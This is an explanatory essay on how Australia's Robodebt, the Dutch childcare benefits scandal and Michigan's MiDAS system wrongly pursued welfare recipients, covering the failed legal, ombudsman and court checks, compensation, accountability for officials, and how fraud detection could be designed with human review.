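Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, devised Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that using averaged income to work out entitlement might not be consistent with that law, and the department told Human Services that the scheme would need new legislation. A brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 still contained this warning. It should have forced the government to either change the law or drop averaging.

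The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people whom Holmes had referred for investigation, describes what happened instead. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, told Malisa Golightly, a senior official at Human Services, that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, the manager responsible for the proposal at Human Services, assured two of Wilson's officials that a revised version would not use averaging to calculate debts. He had the references to averaging removed from the proposal and a sentence added saying that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income, but the scheme itself stayed the same. On 25 March a Cabinet committee approved it based on a submission that mentioned neither averaging nor the need for legislation.

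The commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, partly because of the number of cases involved. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, and the proposal was for about 867,000 in three years, or 289,000 a year. Nobody planned to hire the staff for that, and the projected savings were based on software averaging the income of everyone who did not reply. Withnell testified that he had expected a return to manual checks, with averaging only as a last resort, but the commission did not believe him. When counsel pressed him, he agreed that this would have meant giving Cabinet a plan that nobody had worked out or costed.

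However, it was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet too, as Holmes had concluded. Some of his colleagues sincerely believed that averaging the income of people who ignored a letter needed no new law, because they saw it as the department's old last resort used on a larger scale. Withnell may have come to agree with them. They overlooked that officers had previously used averages only after looking for the real figures.

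The warning disappeared only partly because of one man's deception. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found that several of Wilson's officials knew averaging was still in the plan and kept telling Human Services in early March that it needed legislation. Shortly before the Cabinet meeting, they or somebody more senior either accepted the Human Services argument or stopped resisting it. Wilson was apparently the only person involved at Social Services who thought averaging had been dropped.

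Officials had a political reason to disregard the warning. Senior public servants generally understood that a compliance measure was less likely to go ahead if it needed legislation, because the Senate might reject it. By avoiding a new law, they also avoided a parliamentary vote on whether averaging was acceptable.

Holmes had raised the possibility that Morrison, who had read the earlier warning, dishonestly avoided asking what had become of it, but the commission rejected this. The scheme was in one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, and the committee worked mostly from finance department summaries, in sittings of four to six hours over several weeks. That is a reasonable defence of the minister, but it means Cabinet provided hardly any check. Ministers relied on a checklist in which the departments themselves stated whether a proposal needed legislation. The commission thought competent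 independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a new law.

In the Netherlands the opportunity came earlier, in 2004, when the Council of State recommended a hardship clause that would let the benefits office depart from the normal rules in extreme cases. The Council advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court. The cabinet refused because the office had to make so many payments that it needed to work like a machine, and exceptions would get in the way. According to the House of Representatives, MPs considered adding the clause themselves but did not pursue it. The clause could have protected the family that was €100 short, if officials had been willing to use it for parents they suspected of fraud.

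When the Dutch office consulted the State Advocate in 2009, he called the strict rule "arguable" and pointed to gentler ones. Officials could therefore choose the harshest option he had not ruled out, whereas Australian officials had to get around a legal warning. The lawsuits and audits in Michigan do not show whether a lawyer considered, before MiDAS launched, if the agency could treat a claimant's silence as proof of intent to defraud.

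### Warnings that stopped inside the agency

The 2015 pilot gave Human Services an early chance to notice what averaging would do. In July officials drafted a brief to tell the department's secretary, its most senior public servant, that most of the people contacted had not responded and that staff had raised debts against them from tax data. Golightly decided not to send it. Witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that she bullied her staff and that few of them dared to bring her bad news, though several also thought her honest.

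Later that year the government prepared to extend the scheme to more years of income. An official at Social Services asked Wilson whether they should warn the minister that it might need legislation. She said no, because "the Government wants to do it".

Staff who dealt with recipients could see individual mistakes but had little power over the rule that caused them. The officer who took Deanna Amato's call in 2019 corrected an error in one fortnight, then averaged the same annual income figure again. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, and that managers have a process for responding to their feedback.

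Legal doubts could also go unresolved. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised. Leaving unwelcome advice in draft lets a department carry on as if it were still waiting for an answer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed that departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not. Also in 2018, the new secretary of Human Services asked the department's chief counsel whether the scheme was lawful. Commissioner Holmes found that the chief counsel had overstated the arguments in its favour, although the anti-corruption commission later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

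Dutch minister Frans Weekers and his successor, Eric Wiebes, both spoke of a "layer of loam" in the tax authority through which information did not pass. In 2015 the authority's top officials made a note to involve politicians in their "dilemma" about hurting innocent parents through group investigations. The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared. In March 2017 the benefits office's technical coordinator told its managers in a memo that the office had made errors in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow the advice or pass it on to Wiebes. Parliament did not receive the full memo until 2020, after somebody had read out the legal advice at a public hearing.

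In late 2014, however, officials warned Wiebes that the all-or-nothing rule could cause parents serious financial problems, and proposed reclaiming only the contribution the parents had failed to pay. He supported the idea and was prepared to discuss it with Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister. Asscher's officials opposed any change, the tax officials dropped the proposal, and Wiebes gave it no further thought.

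In Australia and the Netherlands, one department ran the system and another was responsible for the law. Social Services relied on what Human Services said about how Robodebt worked. The Dutch tax authority thought it could not soften its approach unless the social affairs ministry changed the law. In September 2014 Asscher, the social affairs minister, referred MPs to the finance ministry for a solution. Officials in each department could therefore regard the harm as another department's responsibility.

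### Why the Dutch reviewers did not catch the model's mistakes

The Dutch officials who reviewed applications were badly placed to catch the risk classification model's false positives because they did not know why it had selected each application.

Suppose the model picks an application for rent benefit mainly because the stated rent is a round number. An official who knew this could ask for the lease, see that the rent really was €600 and approve the application. An official who knows only that the application is high-risk has to look for anything that might be wrong, and may ask for far more evidence. Each extra request gives an honest applicant another chance to slip up. If there is a 5 per cent chance of failing to produce any one document, and these chances are independent, the probability of missing at least one is:

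Two documents: 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

Ten documents: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) acknowledged that staff could stop childcare benefit over missing information. An honest parent who lost one document might therefore be counted in the statistics as a correct selection.

Giving staff the reasons would have helped them ask better questions and finish sooner. But it would not have protected a parent who really was €100 short, since officials would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule. MiDAS had the same weakness, because even when staff decided cases themselves, they had to follow the rules built into the software.

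### Appeals that corrected one case at a time

Robodebt recipients could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 Carney, then a member of the tribunal, and some of his colleagues decided that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The government accepted defeat in those cases instead of appealing to get a ruling on the principle, and it went on averaging other people's income.

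First-tier tribunal decisions did not stop Robodebt sooner for three reasons. Each decision applied only to the person who had appealed and did not bind other tribunal members. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not use the arguments. And the departments had no dependable way to alert senior officials to important rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended fixing the last two problems. It also recommended training the department's lawyers in when to recommend an appeal and in the government's duty to conduct litigation fairly.

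A tribunal can decide every appeal correctly without stopping the system from issuing false debts. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 false debts a week, 5 per cent of the recipients appeal and all of them win. After a year the tribunal has cancelled 2,600 debts and 49,400 remain. The agency loses little money, because it gives up only what it claimed in the cancelled debts. Each successful appeal also ends the complaint of someone who had the evidence and persistence to show what was wrong. To end the harm, someone must be able to challenge the rule itself and get a decision that applies to everyone affected.

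The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, did interpret the law in a way that applied to everyone, but for years its interpretation was wrong. The benefits office deliberately sought rulings that would confirm its strict approach. The court allowed it to reclaim a whole year's benefit from parents who had not paid their full contribution, and later from parents who had made administrative errors. After a ruling on 19 December 2012, officials told Weekers that he no longer had a legal alternative to full recovery. The House of Representatives found that the court and the administration had reinforced each other. Officials chose a harsh reading of a law that did not explicitly require it, the court accepted that reading, and officials then took this as proof that they had no choice.

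The court's central mistake was to hold that it did not have to consider proportionality, the principle that a decision should not burden people more than its purpose justifies. The family in the example could appeal, but the court would not consider the family's best argument, that losing €9,984 was far too severe a consequence for being €100 short.

In the Council of State's defence, parliament had left out a hardship clause, and judges are rightly reluctant to rewrite legislation. But the State Advocate had thought in 2009 that the law left room for a milder approach. The court ended the all-or-nothing approach on 23 October 2019, two months before the government changed the rules, so the old law had allowed this all along. By then, the responsible state secretaries had already decided, on 9 October, to work out proportionate payments.

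A later inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the administrative courts had known about the policy's devastating results and ignored them. It recommended moving the Council of State's administrative court into the ordinary judiciary.

Dutch parents had to object to the benefits office before they could go to court. The office took far too long to respond and did not keep its review independent of the original assessment. In Michigan, judges rarely upheld the fraud findings that claimants appealed, but many people missed the appeal deadline because they had never seen the accusation. The agency's losses at hearings gave it a strong reason to re-examine the findings nobody had contested, but it did not finish doing so until August 2017.

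### What did the ombudsmen find?

An ombudsman can investigate a whole scheme instead of one person's debt. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman had noticed complaints about averaging by October 2016 and opened an investigation in January 2017. Its staff rightly asked what gave the government authority to use averages.

Officials at Human Services tried to shape the Ombudsman's report. When the Ombudsman's office sent them an outline on 30 January, one told colleagues this was a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He said the office was short of time and could copy and paste any wording they supplied. Another official wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

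Social Services, meanwhile, had obtained new legal advice. Its lawyer answered a general question in general terms, "without details as to what information source is being used". She advised that officials could act on the information they could obtain, even if it was incomplete. The advice avoided the real issue of whether an annual total was evidence of fortnightly income. Holmes found it incorrect and thought the lawyer had been under pressure.

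On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. The department's lawyers thought the request covered both the 2014 warning and the new advice, and a draft reply at 11 am on 23 February included both. The reply sent at 4.21 pm included only the new advice, which was favourable. Wilson could not remember making the change but conceded that she probably had.

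The Ombudsman's investigators had a copy of the February 2015 brief to Morrison and had noticed the statement that the scheme would need legislation, so they asked for the advice behind it. On 1 March Social Services sent them the 2014 advice, but said that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns. Human Services had made no such adjustment. Wilson denied trying to deceive anybody, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she had approved the explanation knowing it was misleading, and had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

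The Ombudsman's staff worked out the law despite the deception. An appendix to their draft report of 10 March described how averaging worked, identified its defects and concluded that legislation did not authorise it. The report published in April omitted the appendix and stated that Robodebt was operating consistently with the law. The commission found no explanation for the appendix's removal. The scheme continued for another two and a half years with an independent watchdog's apparent approval.

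The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a legal duty on public servants to assist the Ombudsman, a log of the office's contacts with departments, and a requirement that departments' lawyers oversee replies to the office. These measures would make it harder to withhold documents or negotiate the wording of a report in private. They would not force an ombudsman to publish an unwelcome conclusion, which the office ultimately failed to do in 2017.

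In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families in the CAF 11 case unfairly and taken far too long over their objections, and he recommended compensation. The government dismissed their treatment as an isolated case. Weeks later Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, accepted his officials' assurance that the office had changed its methods and did not ask whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. The report therefore led at first to apologies for some of the parents and an invitation to apply individually for damages.

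Michigan's Auditor General was better at finding missed fraud than false accusations, at least at first. In early audits, it urged the state's unemployment agency to pursue more overpayments. It did not report on poor notices and overturned fraud findings until 2016, months after the agency had stopped issuing findings by computer alone.

### Parliaments that wanted toughness

Parliaments can change bad laws and question the ministers who apply them. But the Dutch parliament had helped cause the problem by demanding a hard line on fraud, so its members would have had to question their own policy. The Dutch House of Representatives admitted that it had passed poor laws and then failed to repair them. In Australia, parliament never voted on averaging because the government decided to proceed without legislation.

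MPs who asked questions often got poor answers. The House of Representatives found that the government had repeatedly given it incomplete, inaccurate or late information, sometimes to achieve a particular political or legal result. Ministers also withheld documents, saying they contained officials' personal opinions about policy. The inquiry thought ministers applied this exception too broadly.

The finance ministry gave parliament wrong information even after the government had resigned over the scandal. On 8 December 2021 it said that the benefits office had not used the risk classification model in connection with its CAF investigations. Journalists' questions prompted another search, and on 21 April 2022 the state secretary for finance corrected the statement. A screening team that helped to start these investigations had added the model's scores to its assessments, and could pass them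 on to investigators and fraud teams. The office had stopped using the model before the ministry made the false statement, so the statement did not prolong its use. There were also few known cases of the scores being used in this way. But more than a year after the first inquiry had condemned the government's record-keeping, the ministry still did not know how its own staff had used the scores.

### What did work?

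Three months after Amato filed her lawsuit, the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law, and two months after that the government conceded. The tribunal cases had not forced it to concede, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit did, because the government would otherwise have had to defend averaging in public before a judge whose ruling it could not ignore.

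Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, gave her help that most recipients lacked. It could take on a case about a debt of less than $3,000 because the result might affect hundreds of thousands of other people. A client paying for a private lawyer would rarely find such a case worth the cost. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider this public role when it next reviewed funding for legal aid and community legal centres. The Dutch House of Representatives recommended higher fees for legal-aid lawyers and looser conditions for subsidised legal help. Michigan's claimants depended on Steve Gray's legal clinic and groups such as the Sugar Law Center.

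Journalists succeeded mainly by connecting cases that officials treated as separate. Around Christmas 2016, Australian newspapers collected so many accounts of wrong debts that Human Services had to revise the scheme, though it kept using averaging. In 2019, questions from the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws about CAF 11 led the tax authority to re-examine its evidence. By 4 June, Snel had learned that the grounds for suspecting those parents were too weak. Press attention could also push officials in the opposite direction, as when RTL's report on Bulgarian fraud set off the political panic of 2013.

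A few politicians helped by refusing to accept general reassurances. In August 2019 the Dutch Socialist Party published a collection of parents' cases, and MPs then pressed for details of the "intent or gross negligence" label. Snel had agreed over the summer that forced collection could continue in the other CAF cases, and suspended it in November only when parliament insisted. The MP Bart Snels proposed the motion that led to the 2020 inquiry. In Michigan, Sander Levin kept pressing for a review of every computer-made finding after the agency had checked fewer than half.

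### Which failures cost the most time?

The table compares when each check could realistically have worked with when the practice ended. Robodebt stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, the Dutch all-or-nothing rule ended in October 2019, and Michigan's fully automated findings ended in August 2015. The ranking is a judgement, because it assumes that officials would have acted on any warning or ruling they received.

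| What failed | When it could have worked | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits office rejected its lawyer's milder options | 2009 | About 10 years |
| Council of State upheld full recovery | December 2012 | Nearly 7 years |
| Dutch ministries dropped the proposal for smaller repayments | Late 2014 | Nearly 5 years |
| Australian Cabinet submission left out the legal warning | March 2015 | More than 4½ years |
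| Australian government neither followed nor appealed tribunal rulings | 2017 | About 2 years, allowing for an appeal |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman published without the legal conclusion | April 2017 | About 2½ years |
| Dutch government treated CAF 11 as an isolated case | August 2017 | About 2 years |
| Michigan did not act on judges' early findings | April 2014 | About 16 months |

The Council of State's failure was probably more serious than the one described above. The officials who chose the strict rule in 2009 believed they were dealing with fraudsters, so better advice might not have changed their minds, but a court ruling would have bound them whatever they believed.

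The Dutch choice in 2009 and the Australian Cabinet submission both came before the government had adopted the harmful rule. A better decision at either point could have prevented the harm, while later checks could only have shortened it because people were already in debt. In March 2015 nobody had yet received a Robodebt notice, and an accurate sentence about the law in the submission might have prevented all the false debts.

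## Who was held responsible, and what did the victims receive?

The governments were slow to stop the harm and to compensate the victims. The last Robodebt victims will probably not receive compensation until 2028, almost nine years after the Australian government stopped relying on averages alone. Most officials who worked on the three systems faced no personal penalty.

### What was in Australia's $2.4 billion?

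Robodebt has cost the Australian government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Much of that sum is money that victims had paid or that the government should never have demanded. The breakdown below uses figures from the two court judgments.

| Part of the total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds of debts the government had collected | $751 million |
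| Cancelled debts it had not yet collected | $1,012 million |
| First settlement (2021), including legal costs | $112 million |
| Compensation in the second settlement (2026) | $475 million |
| Legal and administration costs of the second settlement | $73.5 million |

The two settlements set aside $587 million for compensation, about a quarter of their total. Some of the compensation money went to lawyers and a litigation funder.

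Katherine Prygodicz led the class action, which began in November 2019. The government had twice pursued her for more than $14,000. Her lawyers argued that the government had unjustly enriched itself and been negligent. By June 2021, when Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement, the government had refunded $707.9 million and promised to refund the rest. According to the Federal Court of Australia, Murphy therefore saw the remaining claims as mostly about interest on the money. He doubted that the government had owed recipients a duty of care, which made damages for distress hard to win.

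After $8.4 million in legal costs, the $112 million came to about $260 for each of the 394,000 people eligible. Another 254,000 members of the class action received none of the money. Murphy considered the claims of 202,000 of them weak, and most of the others had never paid anything towards their debts.

### Why did the case reopen?

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that the lawyers did not have this evidence earlier because it was not relevant to the claims they were making at the time.

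In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought permission to appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. Officials commit this wrong when they harm someone through an unlawful act and either know that the act is unlawful and likely to cause harm or are recklessly indifferent to both possibilities. The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025 without admitting liability, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it in June 2026.

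Beach thought it would have been difficult to prove what individual officials knew, though easier for the years after 2017, when the scheme's problems were widely known. If the victims had proved that officials knew, he saw little difficulty in holding the government liable for their conduct. But he only had to decide whether the settlement was fair, so no court has found that any official committed misfeasance.

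Under the new settlement, people who lost money to an averaged debt can generally take a fixed payment of $1,750 without giving evidence. Those who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had paid, can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some other loss. People with larger claims can ask for an individual assessment, which can cover financial losses, up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience caused by those losses, and up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

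Unlike the first settlement, this one required victims to register. About 116,000 had registered by the March 2026 deadline. The New Daily reports 125,000, probably because the court accepted late registrations. Either figure is less than 30 per cent of the 433,000 people with averaged debts. One objector warned that poor and vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Anyone who neither registered nor opted out gets nothing and can no longer sue over the same claims.

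Omni Bridgeway, the company that helped finance the appeal, asked for $71.25 million of the compensation. Beach allowed it $35 million.

### Ninety-seven breaches by twelve officials

The compensation came from public funds, so it cost the officials responsible nothing. A taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal bureaucracy, investigated them separately. It found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The taskforce named only Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the Department of Human Services, who had 12 breaches, and her successor, Renée Leon, who had 13. Campbell's breaches included failing to ensure the department sought legal advice and creating a culture that kept staff from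 raising problems.

The number of breaches is a poor measure of blame. Campbell ran the department when it devised and launched Robodebt. Leon inherited the scheme and asked the chief counsel in 2018 whether it was lawful, yet has one more recorded breach than Campbell.

Only four of the 12 officials still worked in the public service, and they received sanctions such as fines, reprimands and demotions. No framework existed for punishing those who had retired or resigned, so officials could avoid a sanction by leaving before the investigation ended.

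### Why did two findings of corruption lead to no charges?

Catherine Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023, in a chapter of her report that she kept sealed to avoid prejudicing future trials. The commission announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate, essentially because an investigation would not add value in the public interest (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). After hundreds of complaints, the commission's inspector found this decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A deputy commissioner took over, heard witnesses in private and reported in March 2026.

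The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015, and that Serena Wilson did so by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Campbell, Scott Morrison, the chief counsel Annette Musolino and another senior official, Catherine Halbert. The commission agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms but distinguished serious maladministration from corruption, which the law defines more narrowly. Campbell's 12 breaches of the code of conduct therefore did not necessarily amount to corruption.

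Morrison's main defence was that he relied on his department's advice. He also testified that he never told officials he wanted to avoid new legislation, and the officials the commission asked about this agreed. The commission added that a minister who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because discovery would have been politically disastrous. This argument is weaker than the others, since politicians sometimes take such risks. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. But three months later, Beach called Robodebt "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility" and quoted at length from Holmes's criticism of Morrison.

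The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it could not use their own testimony against them. It can compel witnesses to answer questions, but in return the law generally bars prosecutors from using the answers against them. A criminal court also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the commission can make findings on the balance of probabilities.

The barred answers included Withnell's admission that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, and Wilson's that she had probably withheld the 2014 legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that without these admissions, a jury would have reasonable doubts about what each of them had done and known. The commission could have protected a possible trial by not questioning them, but the public might then never have learned what they had done. The federal police separately investigated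 a claim that a witness had lied to the Royal Commission. The Australian Federal Police's *Update on Robodebt allegations* reports that they closed the case because they lacked admissible evidence of intent.

Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, lost $11,500 when Centrelink emptied her bank account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Monash Lens' legal commentary, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, objects that ministers can escape responsibility by saying nobody advised them of a problem, and argues that senior officials on fixed-term contracts try to please ministers because they fear for their jobs. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent MP,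 called for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

### Who could claim in Michigan?

Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued Michigan's unemployment agency under the state constitution in 2015 for taking their wages and tax refunds without due process (fair notice and a chance to respond). The state Supreme Court decided two important questions in their case, according to the State of Michigan.

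In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit but limited it to people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. The cutoff was six months before Bauserman sued in September 2015, because claimants had six months to notify the state of such a claim. This excluded many early victims, because MiDAS had been issuing findings since October 2013. Kristen Mendyk, for example, was too late because the agency had started taking her money in 2014, although she said she did not learn of the fraud findings until 2017.

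In July 2022 the court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution, unless the constitution leaves the remedy to another branch of government or lawmakers have already provided an adequate one. The ruling matters beyond MiDAS because a refund does not compensate someone who lost a home while the state held the money.

Three months later, the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024 for about 3,200 people, Bridge Michigan reported. That is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost, with substantial extra payments for those who had suffered a traumatic event. The settlement covered less than a tenth of the roughly 35,000 people with at least one false fraud finding. The others received nothing from it for being falsely accused, though some had received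 refunds under the agency's earlier $20.8 million programme and some had never lost any money.

### Can claimants sue officials and software companies?

Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants instead sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. A federal civil rights law allows claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting on a state's behalf. Officials can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

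In 2019 a federal appeals court let the due process claims against the officials continue. It held that the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was clearly established, and that the claimants had plausibly alleged a violation. In June 2023, after both sides had gathered evidence, the same court ruled for the officials. It found that the claimants had shown serious faults in the system but had not shown that each official's own actions violated clearly established rights.

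Private companies can also fall under this law if they are sufficiently involved in a state's work. Judge David Lawson allowed the claims to proceed towards trial against FAST, which had programmed the rules, and CSG, which had advised the agency. A company could therefore be sued even if it had written the software to an agency's specifications.

Four claimants dropped their lawsuit against the companies in return for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, so no jury decided whether the companies were liable. The companies' lawyers said their clients would clearly have won, and FAST's side said the claimants had conceded that FAST was not responsible for any harm. The payments averaged $45,000, a large sum for each claimant but far less than the roughly $52 million that MiDAS had cost.

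### A resignation and €30,000

The Dutch government resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after the first parliamentary report. Eric Wiebes left office immediately, Menno Snel had already resigned in 2019, and Lodewijk Asscher had given up the Labour leadership the day before. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election that was already due in March, and led the next government.

In 2020 the Dutch finance ministry asked prosecutors to look into possible discrimination by tax officials and a form of extortion in which officials demand money they know people do not owe. In January 2021 prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the finance minister, but the money stayed within the state.

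In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. For the 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025, this minimum alone comes to about €1.3 billion. The full cost is higher because the government also cleared debts, paid the children of victims and compensated parents whose losses exceeded €30,000. Those parents needed a further, much slower assessment. Five years after the promise, the government was still dealing with objections and larger losses.

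Compensation schemes face the same trade-off as fraud detectors. The Dutch scheme required little proof, so it could help parents who had lost their papers, but it also risked paying people who were not victims. NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents wrongly qualified, a claim the state secretary rejected. If NRC was right, the minimum payments to those parents came to €600 million. Australia's second settlement required people to register and to provide evidence for larger claims, which makes wrong payments less likely but leaves out more real victims.

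### What did each country's response reach?

| | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Refunds and two settlements | Refunds and $20 million for about 3,200 people | At least €30,000 per recognised victim |
| Officials and ministers | 97 code breaches and two corruption findings, but no charges | Immunity for the officials in *Cahoo* | Ministers resigned, but no criminal investigation |
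| Software companies | Not part of the class action | $180,000 settlement without a verdict | Tax authority staff designed the model |
| What ended the main practice | Deanna Amato's lawsuit | The agency, after public criticism | A court ruling and a change of policy |

The harmful practices had already stopped before the settlements, resignations and disciplinary findings. Some later changes may prevent a repetition. The Australian government adopted Holmes's proposals on legal advice for budget measures and on dealing with the Ombudsman, so the National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations of its own. Carney concludes, however, that Australia has restored adequate remedies for individuals but neglected ways to prevent harm from a whole system. In Michigan, the agency announced in 2022 that it would spend $78 million to replace MiDAS.

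### Should individuals take the blame?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible, and each can blame somebody else. The Australian taskforce concluded that no one person was wholly to blame for Robodebt and described a chain of individual failures. The anti-corruption commission attributed Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, pressure from his superior, Malisa Golightly, and his branch's ignorance of social security law. Punishing him would have changed none of these. It might also have made Robodebt look like the work of one dishonest manager, when several of his colleagues believed that averaging was legal.

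Officials who fear punishment, such as having to pay damages for an honest mistake, might also put less in writing. Investigators relied largely on emails and drafts to reconstruct what happened in Robodebt.

But sharing the blame among everyone can mean that nobody has a reason to behave differently. Beach said the officials had been "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. An official who pleases a minister may win promotion, while the public suffers if the policy turns out to be unlawful. Some acts, such as Withnell's and Wilson's deceptions, were also easy to attribute to individuals. Pressure from above helps explain these deceptions, but both could have told the truth.

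The case for punishing individuals is therefore strongest for deliberate deception, and much weaker for a programmer or caseworker who followed a bad rule they had no power to change. Senior officials and ministers fall in between, because they had the authority to ask whether a scheme was lawful, even if nobody can prove they suspected it wasn't. Losing office or rank is a reasonable penalty for failing to ask, and it doesn't require proof of a crime.

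Investigators were right to demand strong evidence of intent before accusing officials of crimes, a protection that Michigan's claimants did not have.

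## Can fraud be controlled without repeating these harms?

Most of the harm came from rules about evidence, money and punishment, so a government could in principle keep looking for fraud under better rules, and it has good reasons to do so.

### What can automated detection do?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states had to pay unemployment benefits to millions of new claimants quickly. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of everything the states paid. GAO based the estimate on a comparison of sampled payments with other federal records. The Labor Department thought the estimate was probably too high. By spring 2023 the states had identified only $5.3 billion of fraud, about 4 or 5 per cent of the estimate, and recovered $1.2 billion.

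*The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) reports an improper payment rate of 36 per cent for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme mainly for people outside the regular unemployment system, such as the self-employed. That rate includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. The programme was easy to cheat because at first it let applicants certify their own eligibility without documents.

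A caseworker reading one application has little chance of spotting a stolen identity. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that somebody had used a single Social Security number to claim benefits in 40 states, 29 of which paid. Software that compares the states' files can find such duplicates immediately. Forty simultaneous claims have almost no innocent explanation, which makes them much stronger evidence than Robodebt had. It relied on mismatches between annual income and fortnightly reports, which can arise for many innocent reasons.

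Even so, the real owner of a stolen number may also need benefits. In late 2020 California had a contractor screen its unemployment claims and stopped payment on about 1.1 million of them. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office later found that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate, so more than half of the flags were wrong and honest people lost their income during the pandemic.

Early checks can help honest claimants too. In 2024–25, a British carer who earned even £1 over the weekly limit lost that week's entire Carer's Allowance of £81.90. If this went on for a year:

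Earnings above the limit: 52 × £1 = £52

Debt: 52 × £81.90 = £4,258.80

The benefits department, DWP, received automatic alerts about carers' earnings from tax records, but for years it followed up only about half of them. If it had acted on the alert and contacted this carer after four weeks, the debt would have been £327.60, which is 92 per cent lower, though the rule would still have been harsh.

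Finally, people are biased too. Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals for investigation. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), asked why we hold AI to a higher standard than people. One reason is that software can repeat a mistake in thousands of cases before anybody notices. But it is also easier to test a model before using it than to test an office of caseworkers.

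### A human decision, with reasons and proof

The most common proposal is to have a person decide before the agency does anything that harms a claimant. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* notes that European data protection law already protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing. A more recent Australian failure involved the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically suspends or cancels the payments of unemployed people who miss their obligations. The law changed in April 2022 to make cancellation discretionary, but the software kept treating it as mandatory. According to Carney, the department took ten months to pause these penalties after recognising the problem. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would always be involved in such sanctions.

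Reviewing 20,000 cases a week at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about 270 full-time staff. That is affordable for a programme meant to save over a billion dollars, but half an hour isn't enough to obtain payroll records from an employer. Reviewers who must follow a bad rule will also repeat its mistakes, as happened in Michigan, so they need the power to disagree with the rule and enough time to check each case.

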